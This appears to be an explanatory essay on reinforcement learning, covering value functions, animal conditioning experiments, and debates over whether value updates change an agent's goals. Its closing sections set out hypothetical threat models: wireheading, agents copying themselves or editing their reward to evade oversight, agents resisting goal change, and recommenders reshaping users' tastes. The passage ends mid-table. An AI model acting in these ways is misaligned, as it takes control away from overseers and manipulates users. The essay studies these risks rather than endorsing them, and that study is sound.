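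Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported a classic experiment of this kind in 1981. Rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The researchers then removed the lever and gave the rats pellets followed by an injection that made them ill, until the rats lost interest in the pellets. When the researchers returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced pellets, so the rats couldn't learn during the test by pressing it and tasting a pellet they now disliked.

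These rats pressed less than others that had received pellets and injections at separate times. A Q-learning agent with a table of values would have kept pressing at first, because it updates its estimate of the value of pressing only after it presses. The rats seem to have combined two facts, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed. An agent with a planner can also combine facts in this way.

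Adams reported in 1982 that longer training changed the result. Rats that had made 500 rewarded presses, instead of 100, kept pressing at much the same rate after they stopped wanting the pellets. Their pressing had become a habit. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain contains both a planner and a TD system with cached values, and relies on whichever is less uncertain. Planning helps most when experience is scarce. Cached values become more reliable with practice but adjust slowly when an outcome suddenly changes.

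The test can't show that a habit depends on a value. The actor in an actor-critic agent would also keep pressing, because it stores a tendency to act, not an estimate of the action's value. The effect of long training is also hard to reproduce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had failed to produce habits this way in five experiments.

### The salt experiment

The well-practised rats kept working for something they no longer wanted. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported a change in the opposite direction. They squirted extremely salty water into rats' mouths whenever a particular lever appeared, and the rats soon learned to shrink away from the lever. They then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies lose sodium. When the lever next appeared, the rats immediately approached, sniffed and nibbled it, even though they had only ever found the salt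 water disgusting and had not tasted it since the drugs took effect.

Salt suits this kind of test because laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out. The rats had no earlier experience of salt tasting good to learn from. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* likewise concludes that animals in such experiments can't have relearned the value of salt while deprived of it.

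Cached values alone can't explain the change. The lever's stored value was negative, and no pleasant taste had produced a positive TD error to raise it. Adding the body's sodium level to the state wouldn't help a table of values, because the rats had never encountered the lever while short of sodium. A neural network would probably have generalised from similar states, where the lever had always led to something unpleasant.

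One explanation is planning. The rat predicts the taste of salt and evaluates it according to its current needs. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* argues that a simpler mechanism could be enough, since insects also adjust their behaviour to bodily needs and have no cortex. The essay proposes that the brain learns a separate value function for each kind of reward and combines them using weights that depend on the state of the body:

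V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) + …

Suppose the lever predicts one unit of salt and nothing else. If the weight on salt is −2, the lever is worth −2. When the rat runs short of sodium and the weight changes to +3, the lever is immediately worth +3, without any change to the learned value functions. The sum is exact only while the policy stays fixed, and a rat that suddenly wants salt will behave differently. A commenter on the essay argues that the rats probably imagined the outcome. The behaviour is compatible with either reweighting or imagination.

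### Byrnes's long-term predictor

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, has proposed a different mechanism for learning values, in which several brain regions work together. No experiment has established this hypothesis.

The mechanism starts with a circuit that learns to predict a signal a fraction of a second ahead. Byrnes places such circuits mainly in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem usually accept the prediction, which then also becomes the signal that trains the learning circuit. If the prediction changes because the situation has changed, the new prediction corrects the one just before it, as in TD learning. When the innate circuits receive better information, such as pain or a pleasant taste, they override the prediction with their own signal, which trains the learning circuit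 instead.

Byrnes gives the example of a cold person going upstairs to fetch a sweater. For half a minute nothing rewarding happens, but the predictor signals that something good is coming, the innate circuits accept this, and the person keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, its warmth triggers an override, which confirms the prediction or corrects it.

The brain might contain many such predictors, including a value function and predictors for pain, salty tastes and stress hormones. This could explain the salt experiment. The lever activates the prediction of a salty taste, and innate circuits that detect a lack of sodium treat that prediction as good. The rat's body then responds differently to the same knowledge about the lever. An artificial agent would need some equivalent of these innate circuits for its wants to change in this way.

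Byrnes also proposes a way around the slowness of TD(0), which passes information back only one step per attempt. At 0.3 seconds per step, a holiday planned a month ahead would be almost nine million steps away. He suggests that a thought such as "I'm going on holiday" can be active both during the planning and on the trip, so the predictor can link the two after a single experience.

Byrnes argues that the mechanism would be useful to an animal, could plausibly have evolved, and fits what is known about brain anatomy and conditioning. These are reasons to take it seriously, but other models fit many of the same facts. The models differ in how they treat a series of rewards, and researchers could test this difference. If two rewards of 1 are coming, a textbook value function without discounting predicts 2, while Byrnes's predictor in its simplest form predicts only the next override, which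 is 1.

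## Is a change in learned value a change of goal?

When the delivery robot switched from the lift to the ramp, it seemed to have learned something about the lift and kept its goal. It was less clear whether the robot that overrated the loading bay had kept its goal. The same TD rule changed both robots, so whether an update changes a goal must depend on which part of the agent contains the goal. On one view, the goal is the reward, and values are beliefs about how to get it. Steven Byrnes argues instead that a planner wants whatever its current value function rates highly. Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's dispositions during training, and that the agent need not seek reward.

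### Values as beliefs about reward

The argument for the belief view has three premises. First, the agent's goal is to maximize return, as defined by the reward function. Second, a value estimate is a forecast of that return. Third, a TD update changes the forecast in response to evidence and leaves the reward function alone. If all three are true, an update changes the agent's beliefs about reaching its goal, but not the goal itself.

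There is good support for treating values as forecasts, because they carry information about the world. Goldie, Richens and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, prove that an agent whose action values cover a rich enough set of reward functions implicitly encodes a unique and accurate model of its environment. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose an action brings no immediate reward and leads to one of two states, worth 10 and 0. If γ is 0.9 and the action is worth 6.3, then

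6.3 = 0.9 × [10p + 0 × (1 − p)]

and p, the probability of reaching the better state, must be 0.7. With more possible next states, one equation isn't enough, but each additional reward function can supply another. Goldie and colleagues extracted a model in this way from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to chosen positions. They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were close to optimal for goals that involved the arm's velocity, although the original agent had trained only on positions.

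Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an ordinary PPO critic in Crafter, a game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. They changed one thing about a state, kept the rest fixed, and recorded how the critic's value estimate changed. They conclude that the critic forms a model of the game after long training. The critic also used the agent's inventory as a measure of progress through the episode, and so of how much reward was left. If adding a sword changes the estimate, this may therefore reflect a belief about progress, and needn't mean that having a sword is one of the agent's goals.

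The premise that the agent's goal is to maximise return is harder to defend. The designers may intend this, but a simple TD program only adjusts estimates and picks actions. If the goal is the reward function itself, the designers can change a robot's goal by editing a rule outside the robot, before anything inside it has changed.

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes that people and animals aim at a hidden quantity called basic value rather than at reward signals. The signals are evidence about basic value, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. On this view, updates change the estimates of basic value but not the goal. Reflection can change the estimates too. Someone who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories and then wants it less has changed an estimate without receiving any new reward.

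Under this proposal, TD learning with a table still reaches the right values if the signal is correct on average, but it fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as sweetness would be for someone whose basic value is healthy eating. The proposal also seems compatible with any behaviour, which is a problem, because one can always describe a change in a person's pursuits as a new estimate of the same hidden quantity.

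### Values as a planner's desires

In *My AGI Threat Model*, an essay about how a future AI system could become dangerous, Byrnes starts from a planner that carries out whichever plan its value function rates highest. He argues that the planner's goal is whatever it selects plans for, so when TD learning changes the value function, it also changes the goal. He assumes that the future system would keep learning after deployment.

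*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes the same agent as two parts. One part, the planner, makes plans and has desires, though it starts with none. The other, called a demon, sees the reward signal and edits the desires to match it. If the planner gives an outcome 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it follows simple rules, such as adjusting whatever the planner was thinking about when the reward came. Together the two parts form a system that maximises reward, but the planner only tries to get what it currently desires.

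The answer depends largely on what counts as a desire. Byrnes includes anything that leads an agent to choose one option over another when it is considering both and could do either. By this definition, the robot's switch from the lift to the ramp was a change of desire, and so is any update that reverses a choice. A change of desire is then easy to establish but less alarming, because the definition covers minor changes as well as serious ones. Byrnes doesn't mind if he someday comes to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children.

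The argument is strongest for the kind of planner Byrnes has in mind, which has no access to the reward function and must learn to predict rewards from experience. When this planner considers something it has never done, it can score the plan only with its learned estimates. Evidence corrects these estimates as it would beliefs, but the planner also acts to bring about whatever they rate highly, so calling them beliefs doesn't rule out that they are also desires.

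### The argument from different inputs

Byrnes also argues that the value function and the reward function are necessarily misaligned, because they take different inputs. The reward function takes whatever its programmers connect to it, such as the state of a button or the picture from a camera. The planner's value function takes concepts from the planner's learned model of the world. People can like football only because they have a concept of football. You can't want a pattern of sensations you have never noticed, or plan to bring it about, even though it might be rewarding. Conversely, you can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, which an ordinary reward function can't evaluate.

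A commenter on the essay replied that nobody should want them to be equal. A value function should solve the planning problem that the reward function sets. If V* stands for the correct values, then in every state

V*(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV*(s′)]

This is a form of the Bellman equation. In the commenter's example, an agent gets reward for being high up. At the top of a slide, its reward is high but its value is low, because it will soon be at the bottom. Suppose the top of the slide gives a reward of 3 for one step and the ground gives nothing, while a low platform gives 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the top of the slide is worth 3 and the platform is worth 10. An agent whose value function copied the reward function would choose the slide.

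Byrnes accepted the correction. In the January 2026 revision of *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, he calls a system inner-aligned if its value function rates plans in line with the sum of the rewards they eventually bring.

The difference in inputs therefore doesn't prove that the value function is wrong. Even the thought of an infinite universe could have a correct value, which is the return the agent should expect when thinking it. But rewards can correct the values only of things that have already happened, and many value functions fit the same history. If an agent has been penalized each time someone caught it lying, its history fits both a low value for lying and a low value for getting caught. These two values would lead a planner to behave differently when nobody is watching.

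### Reward as a cause of dispositions

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that, during training, reward affects a policy only through updates, which make certain actions more likely in certain situations. The resulting dispositions depend on what the agent was responding to when the reward came, usually something in the world, such as a piece of trash. Training can therefore produce an agent that puts trash in the bin and has no interest in reward.

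Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something the agent must enjoy. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash away. The robot later works out that it could press the button itself. Doing so would make it more likely to press the button again, but its training has given it no reason to want that. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

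One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only at the goal and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness. Selection alone therefore doesn't determine what the agent pursues, and Turner accepts that some agents may seek reward. He has since come to think this more likely for language models, which know about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

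In a note added in 2023, Turner limits his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The essay applies less well to a small agent with a table of values. Value iteration repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of its neighbours. Turner describes how the value of a huge reward on the far side of the world would spread back through these updates until the agent set out to get it. He argues that no real agent explores enough to guarantee this. That is reasonable for an agent in the real world, but an agent on a small grid can visit every square many times, and its policy will then come to follow the reward function closely.

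In an actor-critic agent, the dispositions belong to the actor. So on Turner's view, updating the critic while the actor is frozen doesn't change the agent's goals, even if the critic's values become very inaccurate.

### Withdrawing a reward

Suppose a robot can drive to bay A for a reward of 1 or bay B for a reward of 0.5, and either trip ends the episode. After long training, its stored values for A and B are 1 and 0.5. The designers then remove the reward at A. With a learning rate α of 0.1, each unrewarded visit multiplies the stored value of A by 0.9. After six visits it is 0.531, still above B's 0.5, and after the seventh it is 0.478. A greedy robot therefore makes seven unrewarded trips to A before it goes to B.

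A planner that recomputes everything from the new reward function goes to B on its first trip. It adapts quickly both because it plans and because it has the new reward function. A planner that has to learn the rewards from experience, as Byrnes's does, could be as slow as the first robot. If it also used a step size of 0.1, its estimate of the reward at A would take seven visits to fall below 0.5.

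| View | Robot with cached values | Planner with the new reward function |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is the reward | Its goal changed when the designers changed the reward, but it acted on an outdated belief for seven trips | Its goal changed, and its plans changed at once |
| The value function holds desires | It wanted A more than B until the seventh trip | The designers replaced its desires directly |
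| Reward shapes dispositions | Seven unrewarded trips weakened its disposition to go to A | It plans explicitly for reward, so reward is its target |

Byrnes's argument is about planners, so applying it to the robot with cached values goes slightly beyond what he argued. Turner's essay doesn't cover the planner, but he has since agreed that a system optimises reward if it works mostly by explicitly searching for high reward.

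All three views are compatible with the seven trips. The test can show whether an agent acts on stored values or recomputes them, as outcome devaluation does in animals, but it can't show which of the two should be called the goal. The seven trips still count somewhat against identifying the goal with the reward function, because the robot would then have spent them acting against a goal that nothing inside it yet reflected.

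### Planners that use cached values

Many planners both recompute values and rely on stored ones. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes AlphaZero and MuZero as doing both.

Suppose the robot plans three steps ahead using a model that correctly predicts no reward at A, but the stored values of the states on the way to A are out of date. With γ at 0.9, these values are 1 for the spot beside A, 0.9 for the spot before that, and so on. B is far away. From five steps out, the best three-step plan ends close to A, so the robot heads that way. Once it is beside A, the model predicts no reward for going in, but any plan that ends beside A still scores well. The robot stays near A and collects no reward until learning lowers the stored values.

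Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues observed similar behaviour in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). Their agents learned to navigate a grid with two exits, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. The researchers then cut the reward of 4 to 1 and trained the agents only in a small area around that exit, which an agent could leave only by ending the episode. They wanted to know whether agents starting elsewhere on the grid would now head for the other exit.

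Three table-based planners had learned about equally well before the change. One adapted because, after each step, it used its model to update the value of a randomly chosen state, so values across the whole grid came to reflect the change. Another updated only the value of the state it was in, so its values elsewhere stayed out of date. The third used a model that predicted two steps ahead, and those predictions assumed that the agent would still behave as it had before the change. The last two failed, mostly moving back and forth and collecting no reward. Sarsa(λ) did better than both because it kept walking to the old exit and collecting a reward of 1.

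Larger systems had similar trouble. *The LoCA Regret* (2020), which introduced an earlier version of this test, found that MuZero adapted to such a change better than Sarsa(λ) but much less well than an ideal planner. Wan and colleagues found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn models from images, also adapted poorly. Newer systems may do better, but an agent that plans won't necessarily respond quickly to a new reward.

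Byrnes's view implies that the hovering robot wants to be beside A. On the belief view, the robot has two conflicting beliefs, one that A gives no reward and the other that the spot beside A leads to a reward. The belief view seems better here because the robot already has the information to resolve the conflict. Wan's successful planner resolved it just by applying its model to more states.

### Ends and means

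A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Byrnes gives the example of two people who want to stay alive, one because life is wonderful and the other because they want to finish a novel. Only the second person's reason would disappear once the novel was done.

A single stored value doesn't record this difference. Suppose bay A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the only way to reach it is through a corridor that gives no reward. Without discounting, the bay and the corridor both have a value of 1. The agent stores only this total, not how much of it comes from the next reward.

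The missing distinction matters when the designers withdraw the reward at A. The corridor's value falls more slowly than the bay's because it moves toward the bay's value, which is itself still falling. With α at 0.1, after seven trips the bay is worth 0.478 and the corridor 0.850, although the corridor itself never gave a reward. If the robot compares the corridor with an alternative worth 0.5, it makes 17 useless trips before it switches.

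An agent could keep a separate estimate of immediate reward, as MuZero does, and subtract it from the total value to find how much depends on later events. This identifies final goals only if the agent is rewarded for the things it wants for their own sake. Byrnes notes that the brain's value function doesn't seem to have a built-in distinction between final and instrumental goals. De Font-Reaulx argues further that nothing has final or instrumental value "full stop", because every motivation tracks the same expected basic value.

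Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show what can happen when designers confuse reward with value. The paper is about errors in the reward function, so it applies to TD updates only by analogy. In its main example, an agent starts in a common state with no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. The next state is a means to an end and gives a reward of −1 per step. From there the agent can stay or move to the final goal, which gives a reward of M and returns it to the common state.

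Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. A full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the designers' reward function is correct except that it gives +1 for the intermediate state. Under this function, the full cycle earns about 0.21 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 1. An agent that maximises the faulty reward will stay there forever and earn a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

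Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion with a number β between 0 and 1. Apart from a change of scale or an added constant, the faulty reward function is

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

They prove that for any fixed amount of confusion, however small, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They expect similar failures in more complex environments, but say this exact formula is probably too strict to hold there.

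The confusion between reward and value can arise when a program learns a reward function from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables better or may only want to be healthy. A common learning method assumes that people compare short stretches of behaviour by the rewards within them. If people also consider where each stretch leads, and the program learns from comparisons of single steps, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. In an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed there.

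An ordinary value function doesn't cause this problem by itself, because an agent with correct values passes through the intermediate state to reach the final goal, which has a higher value. The problem arises when part of the system collects value at every step as though it were reward. A planner would make this mistake if it added up the learned values of all the states along a path instead of adding only the last state's value.

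### Which updates count as a change of goal

Engineers can classify an update by comparing copies of the agent from before and after it. They give both copies the same accurate information about what each action leads to, and let them work out their choices again. If the copies still choose different outcomes, the update changed a goal; otherwise, it changed only the agent's beliefs. Engineers can use this test without deciding whether reward was the agent's original goal.

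The comparison is about outcomes, so the robot's switch from the lift to the ramp isn't a change of goal. Once both copies know how often the lift is waiting, they choose the same route. Most policy churn wouldn't count either if, as in many Atari situations, the choice of action makes little difference to the result. An update to a critic whose actor is frozen also wouldn't count, because it changes no choices. The planner that hovers beside A has an outdated belief, because it would leave if it recalculated its stored values.

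An agent with only a table of values can learn only from experience. Engineers would have to let both copies learn from the same representative trips, including trips to places that one of them would avoid, and decide how many trips to allow. Correcting the belief about bay A takes seven trips. If correcting an estimate took a million, people who rely on the robot might reasonably treat the error as a change of goal, so for these agents the distinction between a mistaken belief and a changed goal is partly a matter of degree.

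The robot that overrates the loading bay is therefore mistaken if ordinary trips bring its estimate back down. In Redish's model of addiction, accurate experience instead raises the drug's stored value further with every use, so by this criterion the drug user's goal has changed.

Byrnes gives an example of the same kind of change in a planner. A programmer who wants to solve climate change builds an AI system to do what the programmer wants. After many updates, the system may want to solve climate change for its own sake. If the programmer then changed their mind and told copies of the system from before and after the updates, the earlier copy would stop working on climate change and the later one would continue.

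## How continued value learning could lead an agent away from its designers' intent

Byrnes's essay *My AGI Threat Model* describes several ways ordinary value learning could produce a change like the one in his climate example. He imagines a future system with a learned world model, a planner, and a value function that learns by some extended form of TD. All three keep learning after deployment.

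### Why a capable agent might have to update its values

Byrnes considers continued updating unavoidable. If someone explains a new idea to the agent in conversation, the agent should still be able to use it next year, so its model of the world has to change. It also needs a value for the idea. Suppose an agent that solves equations hears about the trick of differentiating both sides. It gives the trick an initial value of 0, tries it on one kind of problem, and reaches a position worth 5. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the TD error is 4.5, and the trick's value for that kind of problem rises to 0.45. On other problems the trick doesn't help, and its value stays at 0. An agent with frozen values could remember the trick but couldn't learn through TD when to use it.

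In Byrnes's example, an agent values inventing a better microscope, and its planner finds that a smaller laser would make this possible. TD learning then gives this subgoal a value of its own, based on the value of the next state. If the microscope is worth 10 and the laser brings no reward itself, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the target for the laser 9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update raises the laser's value from 0 to 0.9. After enough updates, the agent may pursue smaller lasers without considering the microscope, because the stored value doesn't record what the laser was for.

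A commenter on the essay doubted that any of this requires online learning. Researchers were increasingly training systems on fixed data, and many had concluded from the language model GPT-3 that a system trained on varied enough data learns how to learn, so it can pick up new ideas without changing its weights. Byrnes acknowledged that many reasonable people agreed with the commenter and that it was hard to be sure, but he remained sceptical that such a model could do everything people want from a very capable AI system.

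Language-model agents now routinely use ideas from earlier in a conversation or from stored notes while their weights stay fixed, which supports the commenter. The argument from subgoals also has a gap, because a planner that can look ahead from the laser to the microscope can calculate the laser's value when it needs it. Stored values save work when the goal is too many steps away for the planner to reach. Online value learning therefore looks useful for a capable agent, but Byrnes hasn't shown that it is unavoidable.

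### How the learned values could go wrong

One problem is that rewards are ambiguous. The TD error shows that the agent's forecast was wrong, but not which feature of the situation was responsible. Suppose the delivery robot's scanner beeps at every handover, and the robot values a handover by adding a weight for the parcel to a weight for the beep. Both features are present whenever the reward of 10 arrives, so both weights rise to 5. If the robot later finds a way to set off the scanner without a parcel, it will expect a return of 5 from the beep alone.

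By trying this, the robot would learn that a beep alone earns nothing, and with enough experience of both cases its weights would move to 10 and 0. Byrnes's extreme case is harder to correct. An agent might come to value the reward signal itself, which would lead it to seize control of the signal if it could, a behavior researchers call wireheading. The signal is present every time the agent gets a reward, so this value fits any history of rewards equally well.

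Credit can also go to the wrong thing even when there is enough evidence to identify the right one. An eligibility trace gives credit to every recently visited state, whether or not it helped. If the robot crosses the loading bay two steps before the step that earns an unexpected bonus of 10, then with γ at 1, λ at 0.8 and α at 0.1, the bay's value rises by 0.64. Byrnes gives the example of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and mistook the onset of flu for love. He adds that an agent wouldn't ordinarily try to prevent such mistakes, because its motivations come from credit assignment in the first place.

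Uneventful visits would lower the bay's estimated value again. Misassigned credit therefore does the most harm when the agent acts on it before gathering much more evidence.

Desires can also conflict. Byrnes likes the idea of eating candy and also the idea of staying healthy. Suppose the prospect of candy is worth +4 to him when he is hungry and +1 when he isn't, while its effect on his health is always worth −2. When he is hungry, the total is +2 and he eats candy. When he isn't, the total is −1, so he throws all the candy away. Both totals may be accurate forecasts. But because he acted on his desire for health while his desire for candy was weak, he has no candy the next time he is hungry, and no new experience of eating it that could update its value. The desire for health has permanently prevailed. A reward function that designers meant to balance two motivations could similarly produce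 an agent that pursues only one, and Byrnes thinks the designers might be unable to predict which.

An agent's values can also change when its picture of the world changes. The value function takes the agent's concepts as inputs, so revising a concept can change a value without any reward, TD error or change of weights. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 10 to anything with a mind, then reads a philosophy book and adopts panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind. An ant's value rises from 0 to 10, and the agent no longer values people above ants. In Byrnes's version, this happens after seven years of deployment in which the agent has been scrupulously helpful. A less exotic example is an agent whose goal is to do what its programmer wants. It first assumes the programmer has one consistent set of wishes. When it learns that people want contradictory things at different times,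 its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

Finally, an agent that understands how it learns may try to control its own future updates. People do this when they leave their phones across the room to avoid the temptation of Facebook. Byrnes uses the example of an addictive drug in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton. Suppose a person gives the drug a value of −5, but taking it would bring a reward of 10. One dose would produce a TD error of 15 and, with α at 0.1, raise the value to −3.5. A person can prevent that update by never taking the drug. Some people go further and change the reward to match the value, which is the reverse of what TD learning does. For example, an alcoholic may take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

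This is sensible behaviour for the person, but in an artificial agent it would mean that the designer's reward function no longer controls what the agent learns. The greedy agent at the junction also missed the evidence that would have corrected it, but only by accident. To avoid such evidence on purpose, an agent must be able to plan, predict how an experience would change its values, and care about the result.

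### Whether later rewards would correct the agent

Continued learning can also repair errors. It can lower the value of a beep that earns nothing and of a loading bay where nothing happens, while a frozen agent would keep both mistakes. Silver and Sutton rely on this kind of correction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They suggest that the system could use users' reports of their satisfaction to adjust the reward function and correct any misalignment.

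Byrnes agrees that TD learning tends to move the value function toward the reward function. After the agent carries out a plan, the rewards correct its values for next time. But he objects that this correction comes too late for some plans, such as copying the agent to another computer or editing the reward function. Developers usually watch what an agent does, switch it off and change its rewards, and he expects this to stop working once the agent can plan around them. Capable planners are also more likely to find unusual plans, for which the learned values have been corrected least.

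The commenter on Byrnes's earlier essay proposed that a value function should make reliably good predictions, meaning ones that are good on average and almost never catastrophically wrong. The convergence results for TD don't guarantee this, because they assume unlimited experience of every state, and an agent can't gather unlimited experience of a mistake it can make only once. Planning makes rare errors matter more, because a planner searches for plans with high estimates and so tends to find the ones its value function overrates.

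Another reply is that a coherent agent would resist further change to its goals. *The alignment stability problem* argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent that plans for consequences will try to keep its goals from changing, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. If the agent already has the goals its designers intended, this resistance helps preserve those goals. Turner's *Understanding and avoiding value drift* makes a related argument. It treats an agent's motivations as many learned parts, called shards, and argues that the dominant shards will try to stop others from gaining strength through reward.

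This would limit drift, but Byrnes worries about the same mechanism. An agent that protects its values will also protect bad ones, so it matters what its values are when it becomes able to defend them. *The alignment stability problem* also gives reasons to doubt that the protection would be complete. Protection works best for an agent with a single coherent goal, while an agent with several might end up with only one of them after enough reflection. The agent could also miss slow changes, or defend its goal while its understanding of what the goal means changes.

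Human behavior provides some evidence that an agent can keep several goals over time. Most people who gain or lose a religion seem to keep any goal they had of helping others, and change only their beliefs about how to help. But the essay points out that human lives are short, and that people may keep such goals only because they continue to receive rewards, such as the pleasure of making someone else happy.

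No experiment has tested Byrnes's full threat model, since it describes a future system. Byrnes doubts that any test environment could settle whether the model is right, because the agent would keep learning new things after leaving it. Researchers have tested some related mechanisms in much simpler systems.

### Learners that change their own data

Byrnes's routes all begin inside the agent, but an agent that learns from people can also change those people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's inputs that the system causes. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Such shifts aren't always bad. A collision alarm changes its own inputs by preventing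 collisions, which is its purpose.

TD learning gives an agent a reason to change users' tastes whenever γ is above 0. Suppose a recommender can show an article that earns 0.5 clicks on average and doesn't affect the user's tastes, leaving the user's value at 5 future clicks. Another article earns only 0.3 clicks but makes the user's tastes narrower and easier to satisfy, which raises the user's value to 6. With γ at 0.9, the first article is worth 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 and the second is worth 0.3 + 5.4 = 5.7, so an accurate value function ranks the second article higher. With γ at 0, the recommender would choose the first article, so making an agent short-sighted looks like an easy solution.

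Krueger and colleagues tested whether short-sighted learners behave this way by having an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but lowers the reward on the next step by 1. An agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0 ignores future rewards, so it should defect every time, and the researchers counted regular cooperation as a failure. Cooperation here represents giving up present reward in any way that changes the future in the agent's favour.

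A simple policy-gradient learner passed. Q-learning with γ at 0 and ε at 0.1 failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The agent kept one value for each action and couldn't observe its previous move. An ε-greedy agent tends to repeat itself, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earns 0, and defected after defecting, which earns −0.5. Cooperating gets the higher average if the previous action was the same in more than three-quarters of each action's updates. The agent's estimates therefore mixed the effect of each action with the effect of its habit of repeating actions. Bootstrapping, or learning one estimate from another, didn't cause this failure, because there is none when γ is 0.

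Adding a second layer of learning also caused failures. In population-based training, a program trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still optimised only the current step's reward. But a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the program tended to copy the cooperators. Failures became more common with larger populations and more frequent copying. Because adding this layer leaves the rewards and γ unchanged, designers might not expect it to change the system's behaviour.

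The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that when one learner gives up reward, a different one benefits. This lowered cooperation to near the normal level in most cases, though it still reached 20% with ten learners and copying after every step.

They then simulated a news service. By design, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. A small neural network learned to predict clicks, with or without population-based training. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users sooner. Typically, a single type of user dominated after a few hundred steps. The additional shift appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60%, so only the more competent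 systems exploited their influence. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so the result can't show how strongly real recommenders change people. The network also learned from prediction errors and had no value function. Still, the experiments show that a learner's effect on its own data can depend on the training method as well as the reward, which makes it hard to rule out such effects by inspecting the reward function.

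### Agents trained on one goal and then another

If a designer changes an agent's rewards, the agent may learn the new goal without losing the old one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with agents in small mazes. An agent earned +1 for reaching an object, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other step. The objects came in three colours and four shapes. Agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second object for another 3 million. This produced 108 agents, and another 190 trained with a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward, in at least one stage.

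To measure preferences, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, including objects with a colour and shapes that never appeared as goals. They used the Elo system, which ranks chess players, to give every object a score for each agent. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents mostly chose consistently between objects, although nothing in training had required them to.

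Agents kept their old goals after the second stage of training. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. Old goals could also make new ones weaker. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew, but it cared much less about crosses than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.

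Brown and Young explain both effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers and simulates how training changes those numbers. The agent's network, by comparison, has 4.8 million parameters. In a simplified version, each colour and shape has a number, and an object's value is the sum of the numbers for its colour and shape. Training raises the goal's two numbers equally until its value reaches a fixed level, say 1.4.

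Suppose all the numbers start at 0. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 0.7 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.7, so the second stage adds only 0.7 more. Red rises to 1.05 and cross to 0.35, half of what cross would have reached with training on the red cross alone. Diamond stays at 0.7 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Reversing the stages would leave cross at 0.7 and diamond at 0.35. If the two goals share no feature, all four numbers end at 0.7 in either order. In the experiments, too, the order had a strong effect only when the goals shared a feature.

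The full method also lets some features be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect another. Shapes generally had more influence than colours, and crosses had the most. The table compares the method with simpler alternatives by the distance between predicted and observed choices, where lower is better. For the last column, Brown and Young fitted each method to agents with one training stage and used it to predict agents with two.

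| Method | All agents | Two-stage agents, predicted from one-stage agents |
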